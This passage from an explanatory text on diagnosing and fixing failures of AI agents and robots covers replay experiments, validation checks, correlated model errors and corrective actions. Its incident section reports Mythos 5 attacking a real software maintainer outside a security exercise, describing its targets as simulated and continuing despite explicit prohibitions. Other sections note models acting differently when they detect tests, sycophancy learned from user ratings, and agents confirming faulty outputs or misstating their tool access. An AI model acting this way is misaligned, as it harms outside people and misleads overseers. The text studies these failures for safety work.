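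The inconclusive cases also exposed gaps in the agents' tools. In one, the browsing agent was told to jump to the bottom of a page but had no tool for doing so, and scrolled down one screen instead. After Ma and colleagues added such a tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer could repair three previously unresolved runs. The gaps in the tools were closer to a root cause than any single step in those runs.

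### Subtracting a placebo

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well a model can repair another agent's failed run with one action. Canale and Soulis run a control to account for reruns that succeed by luck.

The agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock levels. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy or a second customer with the same name. A program checks the final state exactly, down to the cent. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that an agent repeated on at least two of three attempts and rarely avoided when restarted. This left 62 failures, with an average length of 66 steps.

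The model under test, called the diagnoser, reads the whole record and learns that the run failed, but not why. It then names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the record byte for byte. It removes explanatory text from the replacement action, so the diagnoser can't pass instructions to the agent, and then executes the action. The original agent continues from there on its own.

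The placebo is the same procedure with the agent's *original* action at that step. The score, called causal repair, is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after the placebo.

Suppose a run succeeds in 14 of 20 continuations after a repair and in 3 of 20 after the placebo. The score is 70% − 15% = +55 points. Without the placebo, the score would include the three successes in 20 that the agent achieves without the repair. Even with 20 continuations on each side, the 95% interval runs from about +30 to +80, so one such test shows that the repair helps but not by how much. Canale and Soulis used five continuations on each side and averaged over the 62 failures.

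The placebo control was essential because restarting at a random step with the original action led to success 27.7% of the time. Without the control, a diagnoser that contributed nothing could have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Subtracting the placebo's success rate brought its score to −0.6.

The details matter a lot. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email to him was missing or incomplete.

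| Diagnosers | Replacement | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models | A new email at step 43 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 2 models | A new email at step 43 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 2 models | Look up an order at step 34 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 1 model | Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 1 model | A different refund at step 42 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

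The last diagnoser's change to the refund made things worse. When the agent continued from step 42 without intervention, it usually wrote a good email on its second try, but every run with the altered refund failed.

Across all 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest score of the 13 models, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 the lowest, at +32.3. This ranking is unreliable because none of the 78 pairwise differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Haiku 5.5 scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

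Agreeing with other models on which step to choose was only loosely related to repairing the run (rank correlation 0.43). Always naming the last step did well on some labelled benchmarks but failed here. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to act at the last step, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

They also had five models supervise recorded runs step by step without knowing how each would end. A supervisor saw every irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one. GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the failing runs was only +30.6 in this role. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no significant gap between them, so a model's skill at the two tasks can differ but doesn't always.

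### When a replay misleads

A restored run may differ from the original without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a test environment in which tools fail at random, then replayed a fixed list of actions from each. In every case, five restored copies agreed with one another, but they differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

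The random number generator caused the differences. A generator produces a fixed sequence from its starting value, or seed, and the live run had already used part of that sequence by the time of the snapshot. The copies had the right seed but started from the beginning of the sequence, so their tools failed at different moments. Saving the generator's position in the snapshot removed all the differences.

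Comparing copies with each other would not have revealed this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to publish a "replay certificate", the measured rate at which restored runs match the live run. The practical damage is unclear, since the final grade was the same in all 24 cases and no language model was used. An exact match may be impossible with a hosted model. Shah points out that the same prompt can produce different outputs even with random sampling off, because the provider's hardware groups requests differently from moment to moment. In that case, an investigator has to compare success rates over many runs.

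The outside world is harder to restore. Liu and Li name irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on replay. If an investigator replays the hospital planner at 11:30 against the live ward record, the planner finds Ward B and the delivery succeeds, whatever she has changed. She could detect this problem with a placebo, because the delivery would succeed then too. Replaying the recorded query results avoids the problem until the agent makes a query it didn't make the first time, which has no recorded result. A replay that can send real emails or refunds may also repeat the original damage.

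Editing an agent's history does not undo its actions. If the agent has already refunded the wrong order, removing the mistake from its history does not reverse the refund, so the history no longer matches the world. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the investigator has to restart from before it happened.

Investigators can also mistake the point where a repair works for the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. In replay, either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would fix the refund, but only the skipped policy explains why the amount was wrong.

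A replay can also start somewhere other than a step the agent took. To test whether the hourly update is a root cause, the investigator can restore the hospital's software to its 10:00 state and set the update interval to five minutes. The patient's move at 10:10 then reaches the record by 10:15, the planner and checker both read Ward B at 10:40, and the tray goes to the right place. Replays of other deliveries would show whether the change also helps patients who move at other times.

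### Replaying a robot's failure in simulation

A physical robot cannot return to an earlier state after a failure. Its battery may have drained, a cup may have broken, or a person who was in the way may have left. But a simulator can save the position and speed of every object and restart from that state as often as needed.

When one hand was late and the push was too weak in the experiment with two robot arms at a locked door, fixing only one fault almost never opened the door, but fixing both always did. Shapley values from those replays give the timing a share of 0.51 and the weak push 0.49. The "point of no return" that other researchers found by restarting simulated robot runs is close to Shah's point of commitment.

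Both experiments ran entirely in simulation, so there was no physical failure to reproduce. With a real robot, engineers have to rebuild the scene from logs and video, and should check that the unaltered replay fails in the same way before testing a repair. If the simulated cup has more grip than the real one, the simulated robot may hold a cup that the real robot dropped, and a useless repair will appear to work.

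### Replaying a real incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, the model targeted a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described the people it was targeting as simulated.

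One explanation is that the model did not know the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In long runs, the software replaces older history with a summary. The researchers produced such a summary at the point just before the model acted against the maintainer, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator with no internet access then answered the model's tool calls for up to 50 turns.

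Anthropic ran its own replays. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) and Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* report the results.

| Replays by | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | 16 pieces of information added | The model continued in every replay |
| The institute | The same 16, plus an explicit prohibition | It continued in 3 of 25 |
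| Anthropic | A warning about harm to real people, before the model had begun | The share of replays in which it began fell from 83% to 13% |
| Anthropic | Explicit evidence of real people, after it had begun | The share in which it stopped rose from 2% to 5% |
| Anthropic | Three other models at the same decision point | They began in 0% to 13% |

Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for why the model continued. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it directly, after about four edits it began to say more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it still continued. The prohibition had a large effect, as it did in Anthropic's earlier replays of Opus 4.7, although with only 25 replays the true rate of continuing could plausibly be from 4% to 30%.

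Timing also seems to have mattered. Anthropic used the term "momentum" for this effect, in which the model's own progress notes led it, after several steps, to treat its approach as sound. The text that Anthropic added before the start may have differed from the later evidence in other ways too, so timing may not explain the whole effect.

The starting point may also explain why results for other models appear to conflict. In Anthropic's replays, three other models seldom began the work. The institute's replays started with the work already under way, and six of the seven models tested frequently continued it, even though they said, when asked, that it would harm a real person.

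Replaying one run cannot show how common the behaviour is, so the institute also built 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a comparable action against an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer.

Such results are hard to interpret when a model recognises that it is in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. In 89% of its runs on the 100 scenarios, it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. Opus 5.5 never continued in the replays, but its reasoning also suggested more often that it might be in an alignment test, so it could behave differently when it sees no sign of one.

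The replays identify conditions that changed the model's behaviour, but not how it came to behave that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the model's training favoured finishing tasks. When they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, its invalid arguments all supported the answer that would let it carry on. Testing that suspicion would require changing the training and running the model again, but the institute lacked the necessary information about the training.

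## What validation checks catch and miss

Most systems that fail had checks meant to prevent the failure, so an investigator also has to explain why those checks missed it. A **validation check** is any test of a plan, output, model or fix against a stated requirement, before release or during operation. The hospital's plan checker and the wristband scan are both examples.

### Four kinds of check

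| Kind | Requirement it tests | Evidence it uses | On the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or range check | The output has the right form and its values are within limits | The output alone | Is the destination one of the hospital's wards? |
| Plan checker | The plan follows stated rules | The plan, and a record or model of the world | Does the destination match the ward record? |
| Language-model judge | The output meets a standard written in words | Usually the transcript or the final answer | Does the log read like a completed delivery? |
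| Test or simulation before release | The system behaves as required in chosen cases | What happens in those cases | Do 1,000 simulated trays reach the right wards? |

The misplaced tray could get past all four checks. Ward A is a real ward, the plan matched the record, and the log looks the same as one from a successful delivery. In simulation, the trays would arrive safely if the simulated record was always up to date.

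A format check is ordinary code that takes almost no compute and returns the same result every time, but it can't detect when the ward is wrong. A plan checker can detect this if its record is correct. AgentRx's constraints perform similar checks after a run has ended. A judge can apply standards that are hard to write as code, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, but it also makes mistakes. Tests before release can exercise the whole system, but only in conditions that someone thought to include.

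### How a bad result gets through

The written requirement may be incomplete. The hospital needs each tray to reach its patient, but the plan checker tests only whether the destination matches the record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents acting for different people or organisations worked together or negotiated. It assessed the final document separately from each agent's conduct, because a check on the document alone would pass an agent that filed a correct document after leaking its client's confidential data.

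A check may also have access to the answer but not to the state of the world. In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, but another agent had the report and the first had never asked for it. Nobody could discover this from the finished document, which reads like an honest statement of what was missing.

Conditions can change after a check. A patient may move to another ward while the robot is on its way, which is the case the fault tree left out. A supplier may update the model after the hospital has tested it. A model may also behave differently during a test than it does in use if it detects signs that it is being tested.

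Finally, the checker may share the system's inputs or its model. The fault tree showed how much protection the hospital lost because its planner and checker shared a record. An engineer can find a shared record by tracing the data to their source. It is harder to tell whether two separately built programs, or two language models, tend to make the same mistakes.

### Separate programs with the same mistakes

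N-version programming aims to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority result. If each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs.

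Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on each of two inputs.

The students had worked separately, yet some made the same errors. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different programmers into the same faults. They did not think the specification was to blame.

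Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

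The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. An especially common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through all three points, which is far bigger than the smallest circle enclosing them when the points are nearly in line. Of the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, 81 paired programs in different languages and 87 paired programs from different coding agents.

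### Language models that agree when they are wrong

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such overlap costs. They had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems, then simulated votes among the programs. Their measure is the share of the possible gain that a vote achieves:

effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

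Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44, which implies that reliability would have reached about 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the effectiveness was below 0.3. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

Models that answer questions directly show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared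 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Using a checker from a different company may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two models. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

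The models in these studies answered questions or wrote programs but did not review each other's work, so the results do not show how often a judge would miss another model's error. A developer can measure that by collecting real cases where the system was wrong and counting how many the checker passed. Invented errors can give a misleading figure, as happened when the engineer in the fault-tree example tested the plan checker only on misread wards.

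### Judging a run from its transcript

Developers often use a language model to judge whether an agent's run succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif tested this on 660 runs by a customer-service agent, 64 of which had succeeded. The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, labeled 99% of the runs as failures.

An overly harsh judge could still be useful if it gave failed runs worse scores than successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif also examined the probability of failure the judge assigned to each run. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. This judge scored 0.433, with an interval from 0.358 to 0.501, so it did not rank the runs better than chance. Using the number of steps in each run alone scored 0.716.

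The judge lacked the evidence it needed, because success depended on the final state of the database and a successful run could end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. Naagarajan and Streif tested only one mid-sized model with one prompt, and a stronger judge might do better. But they cite another study of similar tasks in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies scored above 0.65. Checking the database directly makes more sense when the task is to change it.

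Agents also approve their own mistakes. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose faults in cloud software and classified the agents' errors with the MAST taxonomy. The table shows how often the runs contained "incorrect verification", where an agent confirms a faulty output.

| Model | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
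| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs of any error type, but the gap does not show how many failures better verification would have prevented. Part of the gap follows from the definition, since an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has often just confirmed it. Many runs also succeeded despite the error. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect verification both as a "fatal" flaw and as one that agents can recover from.

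Agents that work together do not make up for this by checking each other. In their 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source to check another agent's factual claim, although agents sometimes repeated a calculation. One agent said it had no web access because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages with a script. When one agent makes such a claim, the others tend to accept it and no agent tries again.

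### How many alarms are real

Even a fairly accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose that 2% of an agent's runs fail, and that a monitor detects 80% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 10% of the successful runs. In 1,000 runs, the expected numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Successful runs | 98 | 882 | 980 |
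| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real. If *π* is the share of runs that fail, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Detecting every failure would raise this share to only 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 62%, so the developer should work on false alarms first.

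The monitor's value depends on what happens after an alarm. Someone who reads the 114 flagged runs will find 16 of the 20 failures without reading the other 886. Automatically blocking every flagged run would prevent those 16 failures but also stop 98 good runs. If reviewers get used to false alarms and stop reading the flagged runs, the monitor won't prevent any failures.

Naagarajan and Streif also calculated the share of alarms that would be real for a detector that reads an agent's internal activity. The detector ranked runs much better than the judge did, with an AUROC of 0.787. If it raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using it to choose which runs people should review first.

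### What a run of successes proves

A tester who sees *n* runs in a row succeed knows that failures are uncommon, but not that they never happen. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 100 successes and no failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3%. If the rate were higher, the tester would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

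Each program written by Knight and Leveson's students had to pass 200 tests, which gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its failure rate. The worst program later failed on almost 1% of a million inputs. A program that unreliable would pass 200 random tests about one time in seven.

A trial can easily miss a rare failure. With the probabilities used in the fault tree, the delivery robot misplaces a tray about once in 9,500 deliveries, so about 90% of 1,000-delivery trials would include no misplaced trays.

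The formula also holds only if the test runs are independent, they resemble real use, and the system does not change afterwards. Running one scenario 3,000 times reveals little about other scenarios. Running each scenario only once can also mislead. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash found the fault at least once in three tries in 89% of scenarios, but in all three tries in only 51%. If a developer edits the prompt, the earlier successes no longer count towards *n* unless there is good reason to think the edit made no difference. In the hospital, a trial in which no patient changes wards would put no upper limit on the rate of failures caused by an out-of-date record, however many deliveries it included.

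In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend. By the formula above, showing a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion successful runs. They add that engineers cannot avoid this problem by combining several less reliable programs, because calculating the combined reliability would mean assuming that the programs fail independently. Experiments cannot confirm that assumption at such low failure rates either.

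### A release that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive actions.

OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

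Experts at the company also talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial may also have shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it acknowledges that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. Its user trials rely partly on the same kind of rating. If users rate flattering answers highly, training on those ratings will encourage flattery, which will then raise the model's ratings in the trial.

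OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025, and by 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' judgement.

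### A model that passed and a service that did not

A model can pass its tests and still give users bad answers if the system that runs it has a bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such bugs, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Bug | Began | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers to some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from 4 September |
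| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| A fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Late August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Reversed from 4 September |

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. These checks missed the bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task.

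The checks may also have missed the routing bug because it at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions where the model usually gets 80% right, about eight questions would go to the wrong servers. Even if the model got all eight wrong because of the bug, its score would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points, and chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points.

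On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more of them to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Complaints rose sharply, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

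A repair exposed the compiler bug. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a problem that sometimes made the model discard its most likely next word. They later traced the problem to a mismatch in how precisely different parts of the system calculated probabilities. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast approximate method for finding the most likely words. That fault appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

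Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and it planned to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a check for unexpected characters, a simple format check that could have exposed the second bug.

### What checks do prevent

Simple checks can remove a lot of bad work. Of the 69 programs that Ron and colleagues requested from coding agents, the agents failed to deliver 12 in the required form, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave wrong answers in the 200 tests. The researchers could discard all 21 before the main experiment.

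Voting also reduced failures, even though the programs did not fail independently. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs per million, and a vote of three failed on 131. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which caused more than half of all the individual failures. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs, because two programs with the same mistake can outvote a third that is right.

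The hospital's plan checker is also worth keeping. Based on the fault tree's figures, removing it would raise the probability of a misplaced tray from 0.000105 to 0.00015, so it prevents about 30% of the misplaced trays that would occur without it.

### When a check is the right fix

A check is a good fix when it can test the required result directly, using evidence the system did not produce or rely on. The wristband scan does this because it reads the patient's identity from the patient. For agents that repair cloud software, Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from a tool, such as a cleared alert, before the agent declares the job finished. The proposal is sensible, but they do not report testing it.

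Checks are also useful when a failure has too many causes to remove one by one. For example, the customer-service agent announced a refund nobody had approved. If the software sends an approval message only after the payment system has authorised the refund, it blocks such false messages whatever their cause.

The system also needs something safe to do when a check fails. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. The delivery robot could keep the tray locked and call a nurse. Patients would usually wait only a few minutes longer, so the hospital can tolerate some false alarms. But if the ward record were wrong so often that the scan rejected trays all day, the hospital would have to fix the record too.

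## Choosing corrective actions and checking that they work

A **corrective action** is a change made after a failure to remove or weaken one of its causes. It is easy to confuse with two other tasks that follow a failure.

When the nurse on Ward B calls at 11:20, someone has to collect the tray from Ward A and take it to the patient, which repairs that one delivery. The hospital also has to protect other patients before anyone knows the causes, perhaps by having a nurse phone the ward before each robot leaves. This is called containment, and because it is temporary, the hospital can accept a measure that is slow and expensive. Prevention changes one of the causes, so that the next patient who moves between updates still gets her medicine.

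A team can fix the result of a failure and wrongly assume it has prevented the failure from happening again. A second delivery at 11:30 would reach Ward B, but the record would still update only once an hour, so another patient's entry may already be wrong.

*RCA2* (2015), the National Patient Safety Foundation's guidance for hospitals on "root cause analysis and action", lists three immediate steps after an incident: care for the patient, make the situation safe for others, and set aside any equipment or materials involved. For an agent, setting aside the equipment means saving the trajectory, prompt, settings and model version before anyone restarts the system or restores an older version of it.

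### Matching the fix to the cause

The kind of cause suggests where to make the change.

| Where the cause lies | Where to look for a fix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general tendencies | Training | Mythos 5 had no exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible |
| A missing or unclear instruction | Prompt | Nobody told the refund agent that it could not approve refunds |
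| The data or actions available | Tools and permissions | A browsing agent had no way to jump to the end of a page |
| A gap between agents | Coordination | One agent never asked another for an expert's report |
| A worn, missing or badly placed part | Hardware | A force sensor could not show which robot hand was late |
| A rule for staff | Procedure | The wristband scan is optional |
| Incentives, budgets or unclear ownership | Management | A company pays robot operators by the number of recordings |

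*Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowFixer, a program that repairs agent workflows, which are chains of ready-made steps that users connect on platforms such as Dify and n8n. FlowFixer assigns each failure one of sixteen root causes and maps each cause to one of seven repair strategies. For example, it tightens the instructions in a poor prompt, adds a format check for badly formatted responses, rearranges the steps to fix a deadlock, and adds automatic retries for an unavailable service. Without this mapping, FlowFixer's success rate fell from 71% to 60%.

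The mapping is only a starting point, because a fix can prevent a failure without removing its cause. If a model tends to issue refunds it shouldn't, its developer could retrain it, but a shop that rents the model cannot. The shop can instead remove the model's permission to issue refunds, which also prevents improper refunds that have other causes.

### Stronger and weaker actions

*RCA2* ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed this **action hierarchy** in 2001, modelling it on one that other industries had long used to protect workers. The last column of the table extends the idea to robots and agents, which the hospital guidance does not discuss.

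| Strength | Actions in hospitals | Possible equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Changes to the building; connectors that fit only the correct tube; simpler or standardised processes; visible involvement by leaders | A tray compartment that opens only for the right wristband; removing an agent's permission |
| Intermediate | Two nurses calculating a dose independently; more staff; software changes; checklists; practice in simulation | A checker with its own data source; more frequent updates to the ward record |
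| Weaker | One person reviewing another's calculation; warnings; new policies; training | A checker that reads the planner's data; a new line in a prompt; a memo asking staff to scan |

The two kinds of dose check differ in the same way as the two kinds of plan checker. A second nurse who reviews the first nurse's calculation may accept a wrong number that a nurse starting from the patient's chart might catch. The hospital's plan checker compares the planner's answer with the same source the planner used, so it belongs at the bottom of the hierarchy.

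The National Patient Safety Foundation asks for at least one stronger or intermediate action from every investigation, because it considers weaker actions unlikely to produce lasting improvement alone. It does not dismiss weaker actions, however. Nurses have to learn how a new compartment works, for example, and a memo may be the best a hospital can do in the short term.

### What hospitals choose

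Hospitals often choose weak actions. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) graded 760 recommendations from 214 investigations in Hong Kong's public hospitals. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025) graded the recommendations from 300 investigations of very serious incidents in three Australian states.

| Strength | Hong Kong | Australia |
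|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2% | 6% |
| Medium | 15% | 51% |
| Weak | 82% | 43% |

The Australian figures look better partly because both studies counted reviewing or improving an existing policy as medium. These actions made up 18% of the total in Australia, compared with 5% in Hong Kong. The rating is generous, because a revised policy still depends on people reading and following it.

In Hong Kong, 61% of the recommendations were for training and education. In one case, investigators found that unclear speech between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist had contributed to a wrong dose of an antibiotic. They didn't establish what was unclear, and they recommended describing the incident at a training forum and a nurses' meeting. Kwok and colleagues would have preferred a specific change to how the three staff communicate.

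The choice of action often follows from the diagnosis. An investigator who stops at "the nurse forgot" will probably recommend a reminder. In the Australian reports, 47% of the contributing factors concerned people, for example staff decisions or communication within a team, although investigators claimed to take a systems approach in almost every report.

There is little evidence about whether stronger actions prevent more failures. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation* (2023), a review of research on hospital investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on recurrence, though one study reported that similar incidents recurred despite several investigations. In another, local managers rated 84% of 277 completed actions as making things better or much better, but they were judging changes in their own hospitals.

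*Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis* (2024) cites a survey in which most of the Dutch hospital executives responsible for patient safety said that serious events recurred. They thought weak recommendations might be partly to blame. Their answers fit the hierarchy but don't test it, because nobody compared recurrence after strong actions with recurrence after weak ones. The ranking is a sensible prediction from safety engineering, but a team should still measure what its own fix does.

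### How far the hierarchy fits agents

An instruction in a prompt, like a reminder to staff, works only if the model follows it. In the replays of security incidents, an explicit prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 every time, but Mythos 5 occasionally continued despite it. Removing a permission is more like installing a physical barrier, because the agent cannot take the action regardless of its reasoning.

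But adding an instruction to an agent's prompt has some advantages over sending staff a memo. The model receives the instruction on every run, whereas staff forget memos and new employees may never see them. A developer can also run the agent a thousand times with the new instruction and count the failures, while a hospital can't test a memo on a nurse that way. The instruction can still lose its effect if the software drops it from the history during a long run, or if a supplier changes the model.

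Unlike training staff, retraining a model changes every copy at once, and its effects don't fade as people leave. But it can have side effects on unrelated tasks, and it may only reduce a problem, as it did with Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Barriers can also fail. Anthropic and its supplier wrongly thought that the models in their security tests had no internet access. To check that a permission has been removed, a developer should attempt the forbidden action from the agent's own account. The developer should also check that the agent can still do its job, because an agent with no legitimate way to finish a task may look for another way.

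The hierarchy ranks actions only by how reliably they take effect, so even a perfectly reliable fix may achieve very little if the cause it addresses is rare.

### Ranking three fixes for the delivery robot

The fault tree lets engineers compare fixes for the delivery robot before anyone pays for them. Its formula for the probability of a misplaced tray was (*R* + *M* × *C*) × *W*, where *R* is the chance that a record is out of date, *M* is the chance of a misreading, *C* is the chance that the checker misses a misreading, and *W* is the chance that the arrival scan fails to stop the robot.

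| Change | Calculation | Misplaced trays per 100,000 deliveries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.002 + 0.001 × 0.1) × 0.05 | 10.5 | – |
| The checker misses a tenth as many misreadings | (0.002 + 0.001 × 0.01) × 0.05 | 10.05 | 4% |
| 90% fewer out-of-date records | (0.0002 + 0.001 × 0.1) × 0.05 | 1.5 | 86% |
| The scan fails a tenth as often | (0.002 + 0.001 × 0.1) × 0.005 | 1.05 | 90% |

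Making the checker better at catching misreadings would barely help, because misreadings cause so few of the misplaced trays. Giving the checker its own source of data would help much more. If it then also caught 90% of the errors caused by out-of-date records, the rate of misplaced trays would be 1.5 per 100,000, the same as with a better record.

Updating the record every five minutes should achieve roughly the 90% reduction in the table. If patients move at random times, an entry would stay wrong for an average of two and a half minutes after a move, down from 30 minutes now. This assumes that staff enter each move promptly and that the hospital's database can handle the extra updates. If it can't, replacing it could be the most expensive option on the list.

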